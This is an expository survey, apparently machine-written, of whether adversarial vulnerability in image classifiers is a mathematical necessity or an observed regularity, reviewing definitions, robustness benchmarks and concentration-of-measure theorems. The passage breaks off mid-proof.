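# Is adversarial vulnerability a theorem or an observed regularity of deep networks?

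## What is claimed, and three ways to read it

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich", "car" or the digit 7. Since about 2012, the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Such networks make few mistakes on new pictures of the same sort, but someone who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small to see. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

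Researchers have observed adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, and several papers prove, under stated conditions, versions of the mathematical claim that it must occur. Summaries tend to put the observation and the claim in the same sentence, so we first describe what researchers observed and then consider what that sentence means.

### The observation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey-scale handwritten digits, they attacked linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they attacked AlexNet, a convolutional network. They also attacked a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, which had learned without labels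 from some ten million YouTube images. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They report that on all these networks, "for each sample", they always found a change that was hard to see.

The digit networks with two hidden layers made errors on about 1.6 percent of test images. An average change of roughly 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same networks. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, they still classified 51 percent correctly. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. For AlexNet the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

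Changes made for one network also fooled others, though less reliably, so the errors are not wholly an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Test images altered just enough for one network to misclassify them all raised the other's error rate only to 5.9 percent. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the other's error rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size.

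It is not special to deep networks either. The linear classifiers in the same experiments had no hidden layers and failed at about the same distances. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) already notes that people often misread these results as a flaw of deep networks in particular, when linear classifiers have the same problem.

A second group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), had come to the phenomenon from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, while limiting the total change in grey level. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files from counts of keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to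 evade, but the group attributed this to their search stalling in flat regions of the network's output. When they added a term to guide the search, it succeeded far more often. Evasion is older still, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work on spam filters.

The 2013 discussion already moves from "we always found one" to a broader claim. Szegedy and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the errors may form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, "much like the rational numbers", and so lies near virtually every test image. They say they do not know how often such errors occur. Taken literally, the suggestion cannot be right. The output scores of a network of this kind vary continuously with the input, so around any image where one label strictly leads, there is some distance within which the label does not change.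 Vulnerability therefore depends on how large that distance is and how it is measured.

### Distances, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An image with n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a point in the input space [0,1]ⁿ, an n-dimensional cube. A classifier h assigns a label to every point in the cube. A change from x to x′ is a list of n differences. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm.

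The two norms give very different pictures of "small". A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits a shift of eight steps in each of them, and if all of them shift by the full amount the ℓ2 length is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is less than a third of that. But a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 can fall entirely on one pixel value and move it by half the range from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. The ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget permits also grows with image size. At 224×224 pixels in colour, an ℓ∞ budget of only 4/255 permits an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

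*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets these budgets for its public leaderboard, with 8/255 or 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. It takes the values from earlier work, which aimed to ensure that no allowed change would alter what the picture really shows. It also acknowledges that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense.

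The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers publish upper and lower limits instead. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that stay correctly classified under the attacks someone tried. It is an upper limit because a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no adversarial example exists among the allowed changes, and it is a lower limit. The gap between the two is sometimes wide. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as it stood at one point in 2021, the top network labelled 92.23 percent of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 66.58 percent under the standard set of four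 attacks. A further attack lowered that to 66.56 percent, and another might lower it more.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far "wrong label" has passed without comment, but wrong compared with what? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different answers in the literature. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Then an input x′ within the budget of x counts as adversarial

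- under the *prediction change* definition, if h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier's output has changed;
- under the *corrupted instance* definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x): the output is no longer the true label of the original;
- under the *error region* definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output is wrong for the altered input itself, so that x′ lies in the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

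The differences disappear under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original correctly, h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance coincide. If the alteration is too small to change the true label, c(x) = c(x′), so corrupted instance and error region coincide. Both assumptions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and tiny changes to photographs, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as nearly equivalent in practice.

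The three definitions are not equivalent in theorems, as a classifier that is never wrong shows. In this example, each image is a single pixel with a value from 0 to 1. Its true label is "dark" below 0.5 and "light" from 0.5 upwards, and the classifier applies exactly this rule. With a budget of 0.02, x = 0.49 can be moved to x′ = 0.505, which changes the output from "dark" to "light". The new output differs from both the earlier output and the true label of x, so x′ is adversarial under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions. But x′ really is light, so the classifier has made no error. Under the error region definition, it has no adversarial examples at any budget, because its error region is empty. If pixel values are spread evenly, 4 percent of inputs have an adversarial example under the other two definitions at a budget of 0.02.

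A result of this sort describes how close the classes lie to each other, so that 4 percent is not the classifier's fault. Under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition, a proof can show that a perfect classifier is vulnerable only if some allowed change carries an input across the true boundary. If the budget is smaller than every gap between classes, a perfect classifier is safe under all three definitions.

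The definitions can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that accept a string of bits only if certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits and the learned rule checks 20. Under the prediction change definition, changing the learned rule's output on a random string takes about 10 bit flips on average, by their formula. Under the error region definition, which requires reaching an input that the learned rule gets wrong, it takes at most 6. For this reason, they recommend the error region definition as the default. It also matches the ordinary meaning of "adversarial example", an input that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a stated small distance of one it gets right.

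Experiments rarely follow the recommendation exactly. Experimenters keep each picture's original label after altering it, instead of asking people for the true one, and rely on the budget being small enough that the label is still correct. Measured robust accuracy is therefore a corrupted-instance figure used to estimate an error-region one, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the true labels have not changed.

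### One sentence and its quantifiers

The usual summary is that nearly every correctly classified input has a nearby misclassified input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, open with a sentence much like it and then make it precise with two quantities, the error rate and the average distance from a random input to the nearest error. The surprise, as they put it, is that both can be small at once. One can also write the sentence as a probability. Let D be the distribution from which inputs come. For a classifier h, a budget ε and a small number δ, it becomes

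When x is drawn from D and h(x) = c(x), the probability that some x′ within ε of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) is at least 1 − δ.

"Nearly every" now means a share 1 − δ of the inputs from D, with no guarantee for any particular input. The formula does not specify which classifiers h and distributions D it covers, or what value of ε counts as "nearby".

The choice of what counts as "nearby" matters more than it appears to. For random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that about 1.17√n flips can raise an error rate of 1 percent to 50 percent. At n = 10,000 that is 117 flips. As n grows, the number of flips rises but their share of the string shrinks, so whether the altered string is "nearby" depends on which of these one measures. In theorems about random networks, the natural distance is ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the input and d is the number of its values. For an image, this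 is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the distance is an ℓ2 change of 0.5, the same as the leaderboard's budget for CIFAR-10, but the theorems fix the distance only up to a constant factor that may be large.

The choice of classifiers and distributions gives three separate claims.

The **data claim** fixes a distribution and covers all classifiers: given how these inputs are spread, every classifier, or every imperfect one, has errors close to nearly all of them. Architecture and training play no part. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a result of this form for any way of dividing the cube [0,1]ⁿ among labels, provided that the probability density of a class has a ceiling and its label fills at most half of the cube. "Every" and "every imperfect" belong to different definitions. Under the error region definition a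 perfect classifier always escapes, so only "every imperfect classifier" can be true. Shafahi and colleagues can include perfect classifiers because they compare the new output with the class of the original input. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues file this theorem under prediction change, though its formal definition is that of a corrupted instance.)

The **network claim** is that networks of a given kind, with weights produced in a given way, have nearby errors even where a robust classifier exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a recent example. It shows that for a fixed input x and a convolutional network of a certain shape with random weights, one step of gradient descent reverses the network's yes-or-no output with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step is on the order of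 ‖x‖/√d. The input is fixed before the weights are drawn, but averaging over any distribution of such inputs shows that a random network is vulnerable, on average, at 95 percent of them or more. It follows that at least half of these networks are vulnerable at 90 percent or more. The result is about changes in the predictions of untrained networks and doesn't involve true labels, so extending it to accurate networks takes a further argument.

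The **empirical claim** is that the networks people have built and tested have such errors near most of the images tried from the datasets used. Each recorded adversarial example proves that one network has an error near one image, as long as the true label has not changed. Extending the claim to deep networks in general is induction, so it could be wrong.

If the data claim holds for a distribution, every imperfect network on that distribution has nearby errors, whatever its design, and the experiments could hardly have come out otherwise. But the experiments don't establish the data claim, because every network tested so far could fail even if a robust classifier exists that nobody has found, or that the usual training never reaches.

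Gilmer and colleagues trained classifiers on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, where the task is to tell which sphere an input lies on. An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. But a directed search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A network that squares its inputs, trained on as much data, ended with no errors. Since a perfect classifier exists and the classes are 0.3 apart, it cannot be true that *every* classifier fails on these spheres at a distance of 0.18. The ordinary network failed because of its own properties and training. Architecture alone did not determine the result, since the squaring network also had adversarial examples when trained on only a million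 points.

Nobody has such a clean answer for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how vulnerability grows with image size, but leave open whether it comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks.

### What would refute each claim

A single accurate classifier with few nearby errors refutes the data claim for the distribution it classifies, even if it is not a neural network and no one could have learned it from examples. If someone derived the claim from conditions on the data, the theorem still holds, but the classifier shows that the real data do not meet those conditions.

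The same classifier might not refute a claim about networks. If the claim is about convolutional networks with random weights, neither a robust classifier of another design nor a trained convolutional network is a counterexample. If the claim holds only "with probability 0.95", a single robust network of the specified kind does not refute it either, since that would take more exceptions than the probability allows.

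One could challenge the empirical claim by arguing that the reported failures were not failures, because the perturbation budget was so large that the pictures had really changed class. One could also produce a network that resists attack. High certified accuracy is strong evidence of resistance, but a failed attack is weak evidence, since a better search may succeed. The word "nearly" may also be too strong. For the 2021 leaderboard network, the attacks found errors near about 28 percent of the images it had classified correctly, which is many but not nearly all, unless the attacks missed most of the images that had errors nearby.

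Every version also needs an accuracy condition. A program that answers "cat" to every picture never changes its prediction, whatever the budget. If real cats are further than ε from everything else, it also has no errors near the cats it gets right. Yet on ten equally common classes it is correct only 10 percent of the time. Without an accuracy condition, this program would count as a counterexample to every version above. Robust accuracy includes such a condition because it counts an image as an error if the classifier gets it wrong before any alteration, so the program scores 10 percent. Shafahi and colleagues build the condition into their theorem, which states that for nearly all inputs of the class in question, either the classifier is already wrong or an adversarial example lies within ε. The program labels the whole cube "cat", so the theorem does not apply to that class, and the program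 is already wrong on every input from the other classes.

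## Theorems that follow from how the data are spread

Several theorems support the data claim, and none depends on neural networks. Each makes an assumption about where the inputs lie and relies on concentration of measure, the property that nearly all the probability in a space lies close to any set that is not too small. This property is easiest to see on a sphere.

### Why half a sphere is close to nearly all of it

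The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. The squared coordinates of such a point sum to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, that is about 0.018. Suppose we divide the sphere into two halves by the sign of the first coordinate. A point in the positive half that is at least 0.1 away from the negative half has a first coordinate of at least about 0.1, more than five times the typical size. Such points are extremely rare, so almost all points in the positive half lie within 0.1 of the negative half.

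The ε-expansion of a set A, written A(ε), consists of A and every point within ε of it. Shafahi and colleagues measure ε along the surface of the sphere and use a known bound: the ε-expansion of a half-sphere covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. A classifier has no reason to split the sphere so neatly, and its labels may fill scattered patches with ragged edges. The isoperimetric inequality takes care of this. In the plane, it is the old fact that a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. On the sphere, it means that no set covering at least half the surface has a smaller ε-expansion than a half-sphere. The bound therefore holds for every such set, whatever its shape.

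### The proof on the sphere

In the theorem, the inputs of each class c are drawn from a probability density on the sphere. V_c is the highest value of that density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V_c = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has V_c = 10. The classifier can be any rule that labels every point on the sphere, as long as it gives label c to at most half the surface. At most one label can break that condition. The proof has four steps.

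1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Everything else, written R̄, fills at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the expansion R̄(ε) covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. Call an input of class c *safe* if the classifier labels it c and gives the same label to everything within ε. A safe input lies outside R̄(ε), so the safe points cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
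4. The class may favour the safe points, but its density is nowhere more than V_c times the even spread. A random input from class c is therefore safe with probability at most V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Every other input of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε. The result covers perfect classifiers too.

With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V_c = 1, the safe share is at most 0.627 × e^(−15.355), or about 1.3 in 10 million. But when V_c = 1, the class covers the whole sphere, so a classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the sphere gets at least half of the class wrong even without an attack. With V_c = 10, a perfect classifier is possible, and the safe share is still at most about 1.3 in a million.

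A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the input's length, which is large. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only 1.8 percent of the length of a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. At ε = 0.018, the theorem allows a safe share of up to 38 percent even when V_c = 1.

The assumption about the data enters in step 4. When ε = 0.1 and V_c is above about 7.4 million, the limit on the safe share exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection in geometric terms. Most points of a high-dimensional region lie next to its boundary, but natural inputs need not be typical points of their region. If they are all near its centre, the argument does not explain why small changes fool a classifier.

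### Images in a cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where no single shape always expands least, as the half-sphere does among sets covering half the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore derive their bound from the normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Applying Φ to each of n independent standard normal variables gives a point distributed uniformly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5. By an exact isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, a set with probability Φ(a) has an ε-expansion with probability at least Φ(a + ε). Because the map shrinks distances, a set of volume Φ(a) in the cube has an ε-expansion of volume at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε).

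If the set fills half the cube or more, its expansion misses at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere, with U_c for the peak density of class c in the cube. For the ℓ2 norm, a random input from class c is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a typo and derive −πε² from the proof. The difference arises because the appendix uses an estimate for the tail of the normal distribution that lacks a factor of one half in the exponent.

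With U_c = 1, the bound is 85 percent at ε = 0.5 and 99.3 percent at ε = 1. Neither figure depends on n, but the diagonal of the cube has length √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as images grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write ε² = nγ, where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value, which makes the exponent −πnγ. If U_c stays bounded as n grows, the probability tends to 1 for any fixed γ > 0.

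The result depends heavily on that "if", because density in many dimensions is very sensitive to the size of the region a class occupies. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube in the middle of [0,1]ⁿ with sides of 0.999. For n = 3,072 its density is 0.999^(−3,072) ≈ 21.6, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is vacuous for any U_c above 6.9. Yet the class is hardly safer than one spread over the whole cube. Shrinking the whole cube to the smaller one moves no point by more than 0.028, so at a budget of 0.528 at least 85 percent of the class is still misclassified or vulnerable. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a robust classifier exists.

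The ℓ2 formula also holds for ℓ∞, since no change is larger in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2, but it guarantees almost nothing there. An ℓ2 budget of 1 is small next to a diagonal of 55, but an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker turn any image into any other. At 8/255 with U_c = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of minus four on the probability. The version with Φ gives 53 percent, but 50 of those percentage points come from the half of the class that already has the wrong label.

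Shafahi and colleagues note that this weakness arises because some sets really do expand that slowly, not because the proof is flawed. One example is the set of images that a classifier separates from the rest by comparing a single pixel value with 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can flip the classifier's output only if that value is within 0.031 of the threshold, however many other pixels there are.

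The guarantee is stronger when the classifier assigns a label to much less than half the cube. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the images in that class are spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, at least 12 percent of them are misclassified or vulnerable to an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 4/255.

Another theorem measures the size of a change by the number of pixel values altered instead of by length. If an attacker may alter at most ε of the n values, each by any amount, the probability is at least 1 − 2U_c · exp(−ε²/n). For n = 3,072 and U_c = 1, allowing the attacker to alter 128 values, about 4 percent of the image, makes this probability at least 99 percent.

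Shafahi and colleagues prove that higher resolution does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid when images are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of copies. Suppose every classifier of the original images has adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance ε for at least a share p of a class. Then every classifier of the enlarged images has them within bε for at least the same share, and the converse holds too. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by enlarging its inputs or averaging their blocks. The images' ℓ2 norms also grow by a factor of b, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the images become so much more tightly packed that the theorem's bound does not get stronger.

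All these results assume that the classifier labels every point. If it may answer "don't know", it can restrict its labels to a small part of the cube, and the guarantee no longer applies. However, an attacker could then alter images so that the classifier answers "don't know" instead of labeling them.

### Starting from the error region

The proofs so far expand the region of all the other labels, which is large. A proof can instead expand the error region, which is small for an accurate classifier. This approach does not apply to perfect classifiers, but it needs no assumption about the size of each label's region.

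Gilmer and colleagues took it for their two concentric spheres. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere, of radius 1, that a classifier gets wrong. Their theorem states that the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

whatever the classifier. By the isoperimetric inequality, the error region that lies farthest away on average is a cap, meaning the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions one coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of share μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Almost all points lie near the equator, so that height is roughly their distance from the cap. The published proof is a sketch that relies on this normal approximation.

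For n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a distance of 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10, so a classifier on these spheres can be accurate and still have errors near most points. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with 60 trained networks. They used three designs (a small ordinary network, one with eight layers and 29 million weights, and the network that squares its inputs), five training set sizes and four random starts. For each network they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the distance to an error by searching from 100 points. The measured distances were all close to the largest possible at the network's measured error rate, and no design was noticeably better than another at the same error rate.

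By the same formula, a cap covering one ten-millionth of the sphere would lie about 0.23 away, compared with the 0.18 measured for the ordinary network that made no errors on random points. The squaring network can be checked exactly because its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. Trained on a million points, it had an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or less, yet more than 300 axes had lengths that produced errors. When it was trained on 50 million points, none did. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that enough data and a proper model class can remove adversarial examples from this dataset. Both the theorem and this experiment contradict Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' summary of the paper, which says it shows that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier".

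*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalized the argument from the sphere to any space in which the data are concentrated. Concentration is measured by the function α(ε), the largest probability that can lie more than ε away from a set whose own probability is at least one half. On the sphere, α(ε) is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the result makes adversarial examples inevitable for every imperfect classifier when concentration is strong enough. This includes inputs spread evenly in a cube and Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces whose α(ε) tends to 0 for every fixed ε as the dimension grows.

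The proof expands the error region twice. Let the error region E have probability μ, and choose ε₁ so that α(ε₁) < μ. Then E(ε₁) has probability at least one half. If it did not, the points outside it would have probability greater than one half, so expanding that set by ε₁ would miss at most α(ε₁). But those points are all farther than ε₁ from E, so the expansion would miss all of E, which has probability μ > α(ε₁), a contradiction. Now expand E(ε₁) by a further ε₂. The result misses at most α(ε₂), so with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂, at least 1 − α(ε₂) of all inputs lie in the error region or can be moved into it. On a sphere with n = 3,072, an error rate of 1 percent needs ε₁ = 0.052, and a second expansion of the same size brings this share to at least 99 percent at a total budget of 0.104.

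An attacker still has to find these errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes polynomial-time attacks for inputs with independent components. Their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and they succeed against any classifier whose error rate is not negligibly small. The share of the input they change shrinks as n grows.

### Images from a smooth generator

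Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume a generative model, a function g that turns a list z of d random numbers into an image. The entries of z, called latent variables, are independent and normally distributed. The function g must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt for some constant L. The full theorem allows any increasing function of t in place of Lt, and the distance between images can be measured in any norm.

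The proof moves the problem into the space of z. A classifier divides the images among its labels, and through g it also divides the latent space. Let Φ(a) be the probability that an image receives some label other than i. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal variables, the expansion of that set by t has probability at least Φ(a + t). So at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a) of all images have label i but lie within a latent step t of another label. Taking t = η/L ensures that the image changes by at most η, and adding up over the labels gives the share of images whose label can change. If no label covers more than half of the images, that share is at least

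1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83 percent. The unsimplified sum gives 95 percent for two equally common labels and 99 percent for ten, so vulnerability rises with the number of classes. If images are rescaled to have the same average length as z, a typical image has length about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is then a fifth of the image's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. A smooth generator with many latent variables therefore makes every classifier fragile. The theorem covers human vision too, so if small changes never fool people, natural images cannot come from such a generator.

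This result is about changed predictions, and the generator could have produced the altered image. If the classifier is perfect, that image may really belong to the other class.

The share of images whose label a small latent step can change depends heavily on how the classes divide the latent space. The bound is exact when a flat boundary separates two classes and smoothness holds with equality. With that boundary, a latent step of 0.01 can change the label for 0.8 percent of images. If the classes alternate in a checkerboard pattern in 100 dimensions, the same size of step can change it for at least 63 percent.

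Fawzi and colleagues also prove that changes can transfer between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no label is too common. Then for at least a share 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ of the images, the same change of length η alters both outputs. This is one possible reason why a change made for one network also fools another, though it applies only to data that meet the smoothness condition.

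An attacker can also use images that the generator cannot produce, which can only make the attack easier, though not necessarily much easier. Any classifier can be modified so that it first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then labels that image. The modified classifier gives generated images the same labels as the original does. By the triangle inequality, the smallest change of any kind that alters its label for a generated image is at least half as long as the smallest change to another generated image that alters the original classifier's label.

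For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent variables and estimated its smoothness. Their bound implies that for a quarter of the generated images, a change of at most 10 percent of the image's length alters the label. When they tested actual networks, much smaller changes were enough. For a quarter of the images, a change of at most 0.2 percent altered the label given by the most robust network, which they had trained on altered images. For the other networks, the figure was about 0.02 percent. The theorem does not rule out a classifier about fifty times as robust as their best network, so it cannot explain how fragile the networks were.

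### A transport inequality

Spheres, normal distributions and smooth generators all have something in common that one can state as a condition on the distribution itself. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of adversarial robustness*, uses a transport inequality. For two distributions μ and ν, let W(ν, μ) be the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other, using the cheapest plan. Let KL(ν‖μ) be the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much ν differs from μ. The distribution μ of a class satisfies the inequality with constant σ if, for every ν that puts no probability where μ has none,

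W(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

This condition means that one can turn the class into any moderately different distribution without moving it far. Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. Multivariate normal distributions satisfy the condition, and so do uniform distributions on spheres and other compact, highly symmetric surfaces. The output of a generator with constant L also satisfies it if the generator's input does.

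A short argument leads from here to vulnerability. Let B be the set of inputs that do not get the class's label, and let e > 0 be the share of the class that lies in B, which is the classifier's error rate on that class. Let s be the share of the class that lies farther than ε from B. Restricting the class to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/e), and restricting it to the distant points gives one with relative entropy ln(1/s). Turning one of these into the other takes moves longer than ε. Going by way of the full distribution can only cost more, so

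ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/e)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s)).

Solving for s gives Dohmatob's theorem. Once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/e)), the share of the class that the classifier labels correctly throughout the budget is at most

exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/e)))²/(2σ²)).

At an error rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 3.03σ, and at twice that distance at most 1 percent of the class is still safe. For a standard normal class in 3,072 dimensions, σ is 1 and a typical input has length 55, so 6.07σ is about 11 percent of the input. The average distance to an error is at most σ(√(2 ln(1/e)) + √(π/2)), or 4.3σ here. (The formal theorem omits the 2 under the first root, but the overview of the paper includes it and the calculation requires it.)

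The overview also claims, incorrectly as stated, that in ordinary flat space with p coordinates, an ℓ∞ change of only σ√(2 ln(1/e)/p) is enough to fool every classifier with high probability. A counterexample is the same normal class with a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1 percent of the time. Even with a change of 0.11 per coordinate, twice the claimed size, an attacker can cause errors only on inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.22, about 1.3 percent of them. Changing the other coordinates doesn't help, because the classifier depends only on the first. Shafahi and colleagues met the same obstacle in the cube.

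### The assumptions compared

The more recent *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats much of the same geometry in more general terms. It defines a failure of robustness as a change that moves an input out of the region where the classifier's output is still right, and it assigns each input the size of the smallest such change. In its setting, the data lie on a smooth surface that may have zero volume in the input space. If the volume is zero, the cube theorem does not apply directly, because the density of the data in the cube is infinite.

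In another respect, Huang assumes more, since the function behind the classifier's decision must be continuous, whereas the theorems above allow almost any division of the space. Huang lists as contributions a common language for robustness and laws for how the vulnerable share grows with the budget. These do not include a proof that vulnerability is inevitable, so they do not weaken the assumptions of the earlier theorems.

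In the table, "vulnerable" means the classifier is already wrong or an allowed change makes it wrong, except in the row for Fawzi and colleagues, where it means an allowed change alters the output.

| Theorem | Assumption on the data | Assumption on the classifier | Norm or distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Density of class c at most V_c times an even spread | Labels every point; label c fills at most half the sphere | Along the surface; also valid for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Vulnerable share of class c at least 1 − V_c√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) |
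| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Density of class c at most U_c | Labels every point; label c fills at most half the cube | ℓ2; valid but weak for ℓ∞ | Vulnerable share of class c at least 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere of radius 1 | Error rate μ above zero | ℓ2 | Average distance to an error at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated: α(ε) falls quickly | Error rate μ above α(ε₁) | The distance used to define α | Vulnerable share at least 1 − α(ε₂) at budget ε₁ + ε₂ |
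| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a generator with constant L and normal inputs | No label covers more than half of the images | Any norm | Vulnerable share at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) at budget η |
| Dohmatob | Transport inequality with constant σ for the class | Error rate e on the class above zero | Along the surface on which the class lies | Share still safe at most exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/e)))²/(2σ²)) once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/e)) |

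## Whether real images meet the conditions of those theorems

The guarantees for spheres and cubes no longer hold when the images of a class occupy a small enough part of the space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region of exponentially small volume. They also prove a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that are far enough apart.

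### What a robust classifier requires

Pal and colleagues scale the images to fit in the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. They call a classifier robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it labels an image correctly under every change of ℓ2 length up to ε. Suppose such a classifier exists. Its failure rate averaged over the classes is at most δ, so at least one class has a failure rate of at most δ. Let A be the region the classifier assigns to that class. The proof has three steps.

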